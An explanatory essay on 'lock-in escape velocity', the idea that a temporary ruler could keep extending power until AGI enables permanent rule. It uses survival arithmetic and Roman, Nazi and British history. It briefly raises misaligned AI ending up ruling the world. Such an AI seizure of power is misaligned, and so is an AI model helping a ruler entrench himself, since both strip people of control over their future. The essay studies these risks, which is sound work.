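# How a Temporary Dictatorship Could Become Permanent Once AGI Arrives

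## What the claim is and where it came from

Lock-in escape velocity is the hypothesis that a ruler, company or country with only a few years of dominance could use them to secure a longer hold on power, and keep extending that hold until artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes indefinite control technically possible. The philosopher Will MacAskill named the idea in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether anything people do now can still matter in the very distant future.

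In a hypothetical case, the president of the country that leads the world in AI asks for emergency powers after a cyberattack, and the legislature grants them for three years. In the second year, a laboratory in that country builds AGI. The president, with a year left, commands the army and the police and has first access to a technology that could staff both with machines that obey him. Nobody intended a permanent dictatorship when the legislature voted, perhaps not even the president, but the vote determined who would be in power when AGI made one possible. The three-year limit helps only if the people in power when it expires respect it.

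AGI here means AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which MacAskill regards as the best discussion of the subject, uses a similar definition. Its argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The paper cautions that very stable institutions might not become feasible as soon as AGI arrives, because AI with the right stabilising properties could take longer to develop. The president might therefore have to stay in power for some years after AGI arrives. But Finnveden and colleagues also think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough to make such institutions feasible.

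A hegemon is a person, state, company or coalition that has far more power than all its rivals, even if only briefly. The president is not a hegemon yet, since he dominates one country and other countries can still resist him. He runs a temporary dictatorship, which is concentrated rule that people expect to end soon, either because the law sets a term or because the ruler's hold is weak, as with a junta that nobody expects to last more than a few months. Entrenchment is any change that makes a ruler or regime more likely to stay in power longer. It comes in degrees. Postponing an election by six months counts, and so does putting a loyal friend in charge of the police.

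### What counts as lock-in

"Lock-in" is harder to define, and writers on the subject disagree about it. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts catastrophes that could destroy humanity's long-term potential by the kind of world they make permanent: one without people, one that can never rebuild civilisation, or one where civilisation survives in a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord, a philosopher, called the last outcome a "world in chains", with a totalitarian regime in power everywhere. By his definition, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

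Suppose that twenty years later the president is still in office and AI systems run his army and police. He could resign at any time, but everyone who knows him is certain that he never will. The country's future is almost impossible for its citizens to change, though the president could change it by resigning. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition because of this kind of problem, since applying it requires first deciding whose options count. That is even harder to decide for beings designed to dislike certain changes, such as an AI guard that is physically able to open the gate but will never want to. MacAskill makes much the same complaint, and he thinks that rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases the word should cover. A defender of Ord could answer that "impossible for everyone outside the palace" is close enough. For most political purposes it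 probably is, but the definition would need to include that qualification.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined forecaster who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot foresee the weather or the exact genes of people not yet born. This forecaster can put the chance that the president resigns close to zero without claiming that anything stops him, so the case counts as lock-in. This definition is the most useful one for an argument about timing because it dates the lock-in to when the forecaster's odds collapsed, which may be long before the twentieth year.

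This definition has drawbacks, which its proponents mostly concede. It counts both a rash decision to freeze one man's opinions and the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries as lock-in. MacAskill points out that it also sets no clear threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable", but he still calls it the best definition he knows of. He also objects to the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. If the United States or China became the world's hegemon after someone built superintelligent AI that does what its controllers intend, the winner's form of government might change a great deal over the centuries, but it could still matter enormously which of the two had won.

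For that reason he prefers the term "persistent path dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and if it changes what one should expect the distant future to be worth. The president's rule meets the first condition if the vote on his emergency powers was close. It meets the second only if he, or successors with the same aims, can last about as long as civilisation does. Many past rulers never meant to step down but died, and some of their regimes ended soon after. Refusing to leave is therefore not enough for lock-in on this test or on Finnveden's, because the ruler must also avoid dying or be succeeded by people with the same aims.

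The third test is the most demanding. If the president's chief rival would have seized the same powers and used them in the same way, then who rules is locked in by Finnveden's definition, but the expected value of the future has hardly changed. MacAskill grants that a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about his values. He still counts the dictatorship as persistently path-dependent, because a dictator may well want to entrench himself and nobody can make him listen to an opposing argument.

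### How the idea developed

Most of the ideas behind the claim are older than its name. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002 about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The idea is much broader than dictatorship. A democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces could be a singleton. Bostrom saw advantages in having one, since it could stop arms races.

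Bostrom also saw why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad country. If a country ruins itself, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as an example of something better. A singleton has no neighbours, and Bostrom thought it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. In his note, he describes how an agency with a decisive technological lead might stop others from catching up, but he says little about a weak or short-lived ruler who does not yet have such a lead.

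The economist Bryan Caplan approached the question through political history in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he asks whether the short lives of the main totalitarian regimes were "inherent or accidental". If they were inherent, totalitarianism probably doesn't belong on a list of global catastrophic risks. If they were accidental, and future totalitarians could learn from history how to last, it belongs near the top. Caplan thought the main weakness was succession. A totalitarian state needs successors who believe in the system, but while freer countries exist, it must expose those successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He concluded that the technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem, and the political danger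 was movement towards world government. After reading the whole volume, though, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause.

Caplan's extracts do not mention AI. By the early 2020s, people who expected AGI to arrive soon had linked it to permanent dictatorship, though with little support. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted on his blog Cold Takes that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel's unfinished report then became the starting point for *AGI and Lock-In*. According to the forum post that announced it, Lukas Finnveden was the lead author and Carl Shulman supplied many of the ideas.

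Finnveden and colleagues mainly claim that, given AGI, it would be feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They discuss only briefly how likely this is. Much of their argument concerns what they call a dominant institution, a body with uncontested military and economic power that can manufacture as many loyal AI systems as it needs. The passage most relevant here briefly describes how such an institution might begin. It would not have to be perfectly stable at first. It could make itself stable enough to expect to last a few decades, use those decades to become stable enough for a few hundred years, and so on. This mechanism got the name "lock-in escape velocity" three years later.

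MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, also published in 2022, has a chapter on "value lock-in". The economist Robin Hanson made an early complaint about the term in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He agreed with most of the book but thought that MacAskill had mixed up different things under one label. The complaint has some merit, because values might stop changing either when one power conquers everyone else or when competition among many powers ends up favouring the same values everywhere. Only conquest and political control are relevant to the president and his emergency.

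In August 2025 MacAskill named this process "lock-in escape velocity" and gave an example in which a group that is secure for ten years uses them to secure twenty more, and then uses those to secure forty. He also made explicit what the 2022 work had mostly left implicit, that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists. Because he thinks AGI is likely within years or decades, he believes someone could already reach lock-in escape velocity. He returned to the idea that October in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), which adds that entrenchment can deepen as well as last longer. A group might at first secure only its own position and later start to fix particular laws or values, and MacAskill stresses that nobody needs to have a grand plan at the outset. The same post gives a benign version, in which a leading country pauses AI development for one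 month, uses the month to think, and decides that it needs another.

### What the claim is not

Many discussions of AI and tyranny concern a sudden seizure, in which a small group gets hold of very capable AI and uses it to take over a country or the world. In the president's case, power comes before the AI. He gains it by ordinary political means, possibly lawful ones, and the decisive technology arrives during his term. The two scenarios can overlap, since a president who already rules by decree is well placed to attempt a seizure later. They need attention at different times, though, because controls on advanced AI systems might stop a coup that depends on those systems but wouldn't stop a legislature from voting to give a president power two years earlier.

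AI taking power for itself is a separate danger. The president needs AI that obeys him, so his plan depends on solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or controllers intend. Finnveden and colleagues note that nobody has solved this problem yet. If people keep building more capable systems without solving it, they think misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world, rather than politics returning to normal. The president would then lose power along with everyone else.

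Extinction counts as lock-in under Finnveden's definition because it removes nearly every other future at once, but it leaves nobody to rule or be ruled. If the president succeeded, civilisation would continue, perhaps as a rich one. The objection to his success depends on a judgement about how people would live under him compared with how they might have lived otherwise.

### The five premises

To get from three years of emergency powers to permanent rule over the world, five things have to be true.

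1. **Short rule can be lengthened.** A ruler with a few secure years must be able to use them to lower the regime's hazard rate, meaning the chance that a regime still in power falls in the next year.
2. **It can last until AGI.** The extensions must add up to enough time, including any delay between the first AGI and AI good enough to stabilise a regime.
3. **AGI removes the usual causes of collapse.** Past governments fell to foreign powers, to the ageing and death of leaders, to new technologies and ideas, and to rebellion. AGI would have to deal with each of these, and also with value drift, the gradual and unintended change in what a person, AI system or institution aims at.
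4. **Domestic control can become world dominance.** The likeliest route is an intelligence explosion, very fast progress that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI, and which could turn a small national lead into an overwhelming one.
5. **Those in power would choose to stay.** A ruler who could remain for ever must want to, and must go on wanting to.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours says a regime must first dominate a substantial fraction of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change. It regards both steps as serious obstacles. The emergency president reverses this order: he entrenches himself at home first and seeks power abroad later, if at all.

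MacAskill thinks a single country could use AGI to lock in its own regime and survive alongside others, provided it can hold a stable share of world power. Defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, would allow this. So even if the fourth premise fails, the president might still rule one country permanently.

The fifth premise is weaker than it might seem, because the president can stay in power without building an institution whose goals he could never change. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build one. The president can instead keep every option open, including resignation, and decide each year to stay.

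## The argument step by step, with its arithmetic

In MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought, the leaders of a world government turn ten secure years into twenty more, and then forty. They only need to have each extension ready before the current one runs out, so they never need a method of ruling for ever.

He borrowed the name from medicine. He explains in a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected series that includes the essay, that people reach "longevity escape velocity" when their life expectancy rises faster than they age. This could happen long before anyone can stop ageing. A sixty-year-old with twenty years left needs only treatments within those twenty years that give her another thirty, and then better treatments within those thirty.

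The emergency president begins from a weaker position than MacAskill's leaders, who govern the whole world and so face no foreign army that could remove them. He has three years, rivals abroad and a legislature that might take back its powers. For him the hard part may be getting the first ten secure years, which the example takes as given. After that, he must be able to use his time in office to lower his later risk of losing power, and each new period must be long enough for him to do it again. If he gains six months by postponing an election but needs a year to replace the generals, he has entrenched himself without reaching escape velocity.

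### Why a ruler can start before he is ready

Finnveden and colleagues had already explained why this is easier than building a permanent regime all at once. They were writing about a dominant actor in a world that already has AGI. MacAskill allows the process to start earlier, but the same reasoning applies.

One reason is that the ruler can pay for a few decades of stability first and for more later. The president's first budget has to cover loyal police commanders, but not robots that will still obey him in a thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with AGI could be so rich that stability would take little away from anything else people want. They accept that stability might still cost more than it is worth, and they think getting other powerful actors to agree is a much bigger obstacle than the expense.

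The technology can also develop gradually, because people would learn to design more stable AGI by building and running earlier versions. If the president's AI guards are reliable for ten years, his engineers have ten years to work out how to make the next ones reliable for fifty. This works only if the regime can survive the engineers' mistakes.

The ruler can also put off deciding what to preserve. Hardly anyone knows what they want the world to be like in a million years, but a group with that doubt could still work toward making its values permanent. It could first make society stable in other ways, then think about its values for hundreds of years, becoming surer of them and less likely to depart from them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that there might then be no sharp moment at which the values lock in. They note that this could describe all of humanity deliberating together,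 but it could equally describe a small group that holds power over everyone else.

Finnveden and colleagues also give a reason why leaders with no interest in permanence might start the process anyway. AGI could think much faster than people do, and social processes and new technology cause most wars and shifts of power. If those events sped up in proportion, a single year would bring a great deal of turmoil. Leaders who wanted only to stay safe and influential for the rest of their natural lives might then need far more stability than they would get by default. To get it, they might set up central enforcement of international agreements, or a system for continually vetting the AI that runs the government. Most of the effort would go into setting these up. Making the regime last ten or a hundred times longer might then take little more, although Finnveden and colleagues admit that each further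 gain could take more effort than the last.

### The chance of lasting for ever

Whether all this adds up to permanent rule depends on the hazard rate. MacAskill gives the relevant formula in another footnote. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance that a regime is still in power at time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The integral adds up all the risk that the regime has run so far. When the total reaches 1, the regime had a 37% chance of getting that far. At 2 the chance is 14%, and at 10 it is about 0.005%. A regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if the total stays finite however long the regime runs. For that, the hazard rate must eventually fall faster than 1/t. (Slightly faster may not be enough. A rate of 1/(t ln t) falls faster than 1/t, and its total still grows without limit.)

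Real escape velocity works in a similar way. Each time a rocket's distance from the Earth's centre doubles, the Earth's pull on it falls to a quarter, so the total energy needed to escape is finite. If the pull only halved, no launch speed would be enough.

MacAskill does not work through any numbers. The calculations below are original, not his, and they use invented risks to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates for any real regime. They compare three regimes:

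- One faces a 1% risk of falling every year.
- One has terms that double in length, as in MacAskill's example, with a 10% risk of falling in each term.
- One has the same doubling terms, but its risk per term starts at 10% and halves each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on.

| Time since taking power | 1% risk every year | Doubling terms, 10% risk in each | Doubling terms, risk halving from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
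| 10 years | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70 years | 49% | 73% | 83% |
| 310 years | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 50% | 81% |
| 10,230 years | almost 0 | 35% | 81% |
| 1 million years | almost 0 | 17% | 81% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would probably outlast one person's career. But half of such regimes would fall within 69 years, and only about one in 23,000 would last a thousand. Cutting the yearly risk a hundredfold, to 0.01%, would only postpone the end. The regime would then have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, but almost no chance of lasting a hundred thousand.

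Doubling the length of each term while keeping the risk per term at 10% is the closest match to MacAskill's wording, since he calls each extension "very likely" without saying that later ones are likelier than the first. The yearly risk falls because the same 10% covers twenty years, then forty, then eighty. Ten terms take 10,230 years, and the regime has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving them all. The millionth year falls in the seventeenth term, and the regime has a 17% chance of lasting that long. But it is certain to fall eventually, because every term carries the same 10% risk and there is no last term.

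If the risk halves with each term, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which approaches about 0.81. The regime therefore has a 19% chance of ever falling, and 18 of those 19 percentage points come from the first 310 years. Each time the term doubles in length, the yearly risk drops to a quarter of what it was.

So longer terms are not enough to make a regime permanent. The risk per term must also shrink, and fast enough that the risks of all the terms add up to a finite amount. If the risk in each term were 10% divided by the number of the term (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the regime would still fall eventually.

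But that might take a very long time. That last regime would have about a 65% chance of surviving for a trillion years, and its zero chance of lasting for ever would matter little to the people living under it. Nobody in this debate needs to show that a regime could last for ever, either. Hanson pointed out on Overcoming Bias that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would probably have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

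MacAskill's test for persistent path dependence is only whether an effect can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life. Suppose civilisation lasts a million years. A regime whose terms double in length, with a 10% risk of falling in each, has even odds of falling within the first thousand years, but the few such regimes that survive last so long that the average reign covers about a fifth of the million years. That is arguably a meaningful fraction, in which case the regime passes the test even though it is certain to fall eventually. With a constant 1% risk every year, the average reign is only about a hundred years, and the regime clearly fails.

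Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is one in a thousand per year, the society has a 63% chance of entering a stable state within a thousand years and a 99% chance within five thousand. The stable state needn't be a dictatorship. But even if the emergency president falls, someone else can try later, and only one attempt has to succeed for a dictatorship to become permanent.

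### When the point of no return comes

A ruler who seizes power shortly before AGI only has to keep it until AI can stabilise his regime, not through an endless series of doubling terms. His hazard rate might then fall sharply all at once. This is why MacAskill says the "point of no return" could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

The president's chance of still being in power when AGI arrives depends as much on the length of the wait as on his strength as a ruler. In his August 2025 essay, MacAskill cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77% on one definition. If the president must wait twenty years, he has an 82% chance of lasting with a 1% yearly risk of falling, 36% with a 5% risk, and 12% with a 10% risk. If he must wait only five years, the same three risks give him chances of 95%, 77% and 59%. The shorter wait helps weak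 rulers most, so it matters a great deal which of these rates is closest to those of real rulers.

AGI is supposed to secure the president's rule, but the period just after its invention might be his most dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up history, and some of that could happen before anyone knows how to use AGI to keep a regime stable. If political events came ten times as fast, a 1% yearly risk would become nearly 10%. His chance of surviving five such years would be 61%, compared with 95% at the old pace.

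"Point of no return" is a slightly misleading phrase, because at these odds there is usually some way back. If the president faces a 5% risk of losing power each year and AGI is twenty years away, he has at most a 36% chance of permanent rule after the vote on his emergency powers, and less if AGI might fail to stabilise his regime. That is alarmingly high, but he is still more likely to fall than to stay. On Finnveden's definition, the outcome becomes locked in gradually as the remaining dangers pass, and most of the change might come in the last few years before AGI.

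People living through the process would also struggle to know how far it had gone. All three regimes in the table have a 90% chance of surviving their first decade, so an observer could learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about which kind of regime this was. The ruler's actions during those years would be more informative. A president who spends the decade on roads and hospitals may be just as secure at the end of it as one who replaces every independent judge and general, but their prospects for the next decade are very different.

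MacAskill suggests an example that starts much earlier. The American Founding Fathers put liberal values into a constitution, and those values have persisted and gained power for more than 250 years, though in modified form. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the very distant future in a direction they would have preferred. He presents this only as a possibility, but it shows that people can influence a lock-in without living to see the technology that makes it possible, or even imagining it. The outcome still depends on both conditions being met, and a forecaster in 1787 would have thought the necessary chain of events unlikely, since it included a civil war, two world wars and the invention of the computer. If the values do become permanent, the Constitution will have been an early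 cause, but the point of no return will have come much later.

### From office to laws to values

Besides lasting longer, entrenchment can spread to more of what happens under someone's rule, as MacAskill noted in the October 2025 post for Forethought. It could also begin without a ruler, and he imagines the whole world agreeing to a minimal set of norms that lead to much more thorough entrenchment.

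Suppose the president wants only to keep his office. He automates the police because human officers might side with protesters. The machines need a definition of sedition, so he has his lawyers write one. Human officers used to ignore laws like that when the offender was a neighbour, but the machines enforce this one every time. Some years later he notices that young people who learned about elections at school cause most of the trouble, so he changes the curriculum. He has fixed who rules, then what the law is, and then some of what the next generation believes, though at each step he was only dealing with an immediate problem.

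A ruler, a regime and its values can last for different lengths of time, so each needs its own hazard rate. The Founding Fathers lost power long ago, but much of their constitution survived. A ruler could stay in office for centuries but change his mind about nearly everything. MacAskill says he cares much more about whether values persist than about whether a particular person or regime does. If the president's successors would keep his laws and teach his beliefs, then the chance that the president himself stays in power is the wrong number to calculate for MacAskill's purposes.

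Deepening can make a regime safer or less safe. Control over schools and courts takes useful tools away from opponents. But a president who wants only to stay in office can leave the churches and most businesses alone, and once he starts telling people what to believe, he gives them a reason to oppose him. It depends on the regime whether the extra control lowers his risk by more than the extra enemies raise it. MacAskill's point about having no plan holds either way, because a ruler can take each step to make himself safer and be wrong about some of them.

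### What the example takes for granted

The risk per term keeps shrinking only if the ruler keeps learning. He can learn from strikes, leaks and failed plots, and the gradual improvement of AGI that Finnveden describes is a similar kind of learning. But a successful coup ends his rule, so he can't use what he learns from it, and experience with old threats may not help against a new one.

Long-lived regimes may be less likely to fall in a given year simply because the fragile ones have already fallen. Suppose there are a hundred regimes, half of them fragile, with a 20% yearly risk of falling, and half of them solid, with a 2% risk. In the first year the average risk is 11%. Ten years later most of the fragile regimes have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 4%. The average has fallen by more than half, though no regime has become safer. So a lower risk among long-lived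 regimes doesn't prove that rulers use their time to become more secure. To support the first premise, someone would have to show that the same regime became safer because of what its ruler did.

The argument also requires opponents to learn more slowly than the ruler. While the president spends twenty years strengthening his hold, exiles can organise, foreign rivals can arm and officers can work out where the cameras are. If they keep pace with him, his yearly risk does not fall, and the first column of the table still applies. MacAskill gives some evidence for this worry elsewhere in the essay, noting that castles and trench warfare once favoured defenders but that attackers eventually overcame both.

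He also expects an intelligence explosion to produce new threats to whoever is in power, such as bioweapons that many people could make or new and highly persuasive ideologies. He treats these threats as a reason for leaders to introduce measures such as widespread surveillance, at least for a time, but they are equally a reason to think leaders might fall before those measures are in place. The outcome would depend on how unequal access to AI is. The president has a better chance than earlier rulers of getting far ahead of his opponents because he gets AGI first, and a better chance still if he can keep it from everyone else. If his opponents get comparable systems soon afterwards, he loses much of the advantage.

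Finally, the ruler has to keep wanting power. Two days after MacAskill published the October post, a reader, Jacob Watts, commented under the Forethought piece that the example of a government locking in its own power seems to hold motives constant. He read it as the claim that power lets its holder accumulate more power. He contrasted this with the benign version, in which people extend a pause to keep thinking. There, he said, the motives themselves are changing, and it is less clear why each extension should lead to a longer one.

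Watts is right about the example, but the assumption is less of a weakness for a would-be dictator than it looks. MacAskill argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a president who gives up nationalism for religion still has a reason to stay in office. A change of motive ends the process only if it makes him willing to leave, or if he hands power to someone who is. His original values may well disappear, though. Hanson made a related objection in 2022, pointing out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can long outlive their members and still change their values greatly. People change their values during their lives, and even software, which could in principle last for ever, tends to rot. He was arguing that an immortal AI need not have stable values, but a series of mortal presidents would have the same problem.

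The regime in the last column of the table has an 81% chance of lasting for ever. If there is also a 2% chance in each term that the ruler or a successor gives up power voluntarily, the chance of surviving ten terms drops from 81% to 66%, the chance of reaching a million years drops to 58%, and the chance of lasting for ever drops to zero. A ruler who wants his regime to be permanent therefore has to make his own resolve and his successors' more dependable with every term, just as he does with his police.

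## What past rulers did with temporary power, and how long they lasted

The Romans deliberately gave temporary power to single rulers, and for a long time this worked. According to tradition, they appointed their first dictator around 500 BC. In an emergency, the Senate would ask one of the two consuls, the elected heads of the republic, to name a man who could overrule nearly everyone else. The dictator had a stated task and at most six months to do it. Some dictators fought wars, while others only had to hold an election while the consuls were away with the army, or hammer a nail into a temple wall as a ritual meant to end a plague.

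Over the next three centuries, dozens of men held the office and gave it back. The best known is Cincinnatus, who according to Livy left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a surrounded army and resigned after sixteen days. That story is partly legend, but Fabius Maximus, dictator during Hannibal's invasion in 217 BC, also stepped down when his six months ended. He would have found it hard to keep power, because his soldiers were citizens who expected to go home, the other magistrates stayed in office, and the Senate controlled the money.

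### Sulla and Caesar

By the first century BC, Roman armies served for years far from Rome, and soldiers relied on their general to get them land when they retired. In 88 BC politicians in Rome took an eastern command away from the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla, and he marched on the city. Appian writes that all but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to go with him, but the soldiers went. After a war in the east and another civil war in Italy, Sulla took Rome again in November 82 BC.

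Both consuls had died in the civil war, so nobody could nominate a dictator in the usual way. The Senate chose an interim magistrate, who put a law to the popular assembly making Sulla dictator with no time limit. Sulla's army had already left the Senate unable to refuse him. He then published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, which removed most of the rich men who might have organised against him, and he added several hundred members to the Senate. The tribunes, who represented the common people, could still veto almost any public act. Sulla restricted the veto and banned former tribunes from all higher offices, so that ambitious men would avoid the job.

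Sulla then resigned, at a date historians put between 81 and 79 BC, and died in 78. He had tried to entrench the Senate's power rather than his own, but that did not last. By 70 BC two of his former commanders, Pompey and Crassus, had restored the tribunes' powers. The precedent of an army making its general dictator lasted longer than his laws. A hostile writer quoted by Suetonius claimed that Julius Caesar said Sulla didn't know his ABC when he gave up the dictatorship.

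Caesar's terms as dictator grew much like those in MacAskill's example. He first became dictator in 49 BC, after invading Italy, and resigned after eleven days. By then he had held the elections that made him consul for the next year, so he lost nothing by resigning. In 48 BC, after he defeated Pompey, he became dictator for a year. In 46 BC, after he won another victory, the Senate voted him a ten-year term. By mid-February 44 BC he was dictator for life.

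Each of these extensions made the next easier. In 49 BC Caesar took the treasury's reserves, threatening to kill a tribune who tried to veto the seizure, so the Senate could no longer control him through money. He then defeated the only armies that could have stopped him. He enlarged the Senate to about 900 members and gained the right to choose half of the magistrates below the rank of consul, and by 44 BC no official could block him.

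On 15 March, about a month after Caesar became dictator for life, a group of senators stabbed him to death. More than sixty men had joined the plot, and some of them owed him their careers. Caesar had put himself at risk by recently dismissing his bodyguard, but taking the title for life also increased the danger. His opponents could no longer wait for his term to expire, so killing him was the only way left to end his rule. Lock-in escape velocity requires each extension to lower the ruler's risk, and Caesar's longest extension probably raised it.

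Caesar's heir, Augustus, avoided the title of dictator. In 27 BC the Senate gave him a ten-year command of the provinces where most of the legions were stationed. It renewed the command for five years, then five more, and then ten years at a time. Augustus died in AD 14, aged 75, after more than forty years in control, and his stepson succeeded him. His main command was always formally temporary, but it became permanent in practice because nobody who voted on a renewal could safely refuse it.

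### Germany from 1933

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. At first Hindenburg could dismiss him at any time, but eighteen months later no one had that power.

| Date | Step | Check it disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 1933 | Hindenburg suspends civil liberties after a fire at the Reichstag, the parliament | Courts can no longer free political prisoners |
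| 23 March 1933 | The Reichstag passes the Enabling Act | Parliament loses control of legislation |
| 14 July 1933 | The cabinet makes the Nazi Party the only legal party | Voters can no longer elect a parliament that would oppose Hitler |
| 30 January 1934 | The new Reichstag lets the cabinet rewrite the constitution | The guarantees in the Enabling Act lose their force |
| 14 February 1934 | The cabinet abolishes the Reichsrat, the chamber of state governments | The states lose their say in national laws |
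| 2 August 1934 | Hindenburg dies, Hitler takes over his powers, and soldiers swear a personal oath to Hitler | Nobody can dismiss the chancellor or give the army other orders |

The February decree made the Enabling Act easier to pass by letting the police hold Communists without trial. When the Reichstag voted on the Act, all 81 of its Communist members were in custody, in hiding or abroad. The Act needed a two-thirds majority because it let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Even with the Communists absent, it needed 359 of the 538 votes cast, and the Nazis and their conservative partners had only 340 seats. The Catholic Centre Party and several small parties supplied the rest. Hitler had made them promises, and stormtroopers stood in and around the hall. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against.

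Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if a different government took office, and it protected the Reichstag, the Reichsrat and the president's powers. By August 1934 Hitler had abolished the Reichsrat and taken over the president's powers. The Reichstag survived, but since November 1933 all its members had come from a single Nazi list. It renewed the Act in January 1937 and again in January 1939. In May 1943 Hitler extended it by his own decree.

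Parliament voted shortly before the four years ended, as the law required, but for more than three years it had been unable to refuse. This makes the three-year limit in the emergency president's case less reassuring, because Hitler needed only half that time. He had advantages that another president might lack, though, including a mass party with its own paramilitary force and many sympathisers in the civil service and the army.

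### Powers that rulers gave back

Ten years earlier, during the hyperinflation, the Reichstag had passed two other enabling acts. The October 1923 act lapsed within weeks because the governing coalition changed, and the December 1923 act ran out in February 1924. Both governments had wide powers to make laws by decree, but neither had disabled the parliament.

Britain went much further in the Second World War. On 24 August 1939 Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, which let ministers govern most areas of life by regulation. The Home Secretary used one regulation to detain more than a thousand people without trial. In May 1940 Parliament put all persons and property at the government's disposal. It also postponed the election due that year, one year at a time, until the war in Europe ended.

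But the House of Commons could still bring down a prime minister, and it did so that same month. After a debate on the failed campaign in Norway, Neville Chamberlain's majority fell from more than 200 to 81, and he resigned two days later. His successor, Winston Churchill, lost the general election of July 1945 and resigned on the day of the result. The main emergency act lapsed early the next year, but a new law kept many economic controls in force. Identity cards lasted until 1952 and food rationing until 1954.

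These outcomes depended more on whether the people who decided on renewal could still say no than on the length of the original grant. Roman dictators had six months, British ministers had a year at a time, and Hitler had four years, but Augustus also accepted fixed terms and ruled for life.

Sulla, Caesar and Hitler are famous because of what they did with their power, while few people outside Germany have heard of the enabling acts of 1923. Anyone who reasons only from famous cases will overestimate how often temporary power becomes permanent, so it helps to count systematically. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney did this for states of emergency in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), using data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If four in a hundred democracies would otherwise decline in a given year,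 seven would decline under a state of emergency. Governments tend to declare emergencies when the country is already in trouble, so that trouble may account for some of the extra decline.

### What happens to leaders who overstay

Political scientists call it an "autocoup" when a leader breaks constitutional limits to stay in office. *Leadership transitions and survival*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex (Zhu 2025), lists 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. Only about half of the 491 ordinary coup attempts since 1950 succeeded, according to figures in an earlier draft by Zhu. The real gap may be smaller, since a president who sounds out his generals and then drops the idea probably won't appear in the data. But incumbents do start with large advantages. Zhu points out that they can purge rivals and restrict the press well before they make their move.

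The damage to democracy also tends to last. Zhu measured it with the Polity score, which runs from −10 for a full autocracy to +10 for a full democracy. After ordinary coups, scores usually fell and then recovered within two years, but after autocoups they fell and did not recover in that time. Peru's score fell from 8 to −4 after President Alberto Fujimori dissolved its Congress in 1992, then rose to −1 and stayed there for the rest of his presidency. Belarus fell from 8 to −7 after two referendums that Alexander Lukashenko held in 1995 and 1996, and it has stayed there. These are the more dramatic cases, since about two-thirds of autocoups happen in countries that are already authoritarian and have less democracy to lose.

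Removing a legal limit seems to keep a ruler in office longer. Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021), in *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, studied how long political leaders and national constitutions lasted from 1875 to 2015. They found that presidents with authoritarian ambitions who removed constitutional term limits extended their time in office by more than 40%. They argue that a ruler who removes institutional constraints gains power at the expense of his most ambitious allies. This contradicts many scholars of dictatorship, who had held that dictators last longer when institutions constrain them.

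Lasting 40% longer would help the emergency president, but it would fall far short of making his rule permanent. If he faces a 10% risk of losing power each year, he will last ten years on average. Cutting that risk to about 7% raises the average to fourteen years and his chance of lasting twenty years from 12% to 23%. He would need other ways to reduce the risk further, because he can abolish the same term limit only once. The 40% figure may also overstate the effect of abolishing the limit, because a president who can rewrite the constitution was probably in a strong position already.

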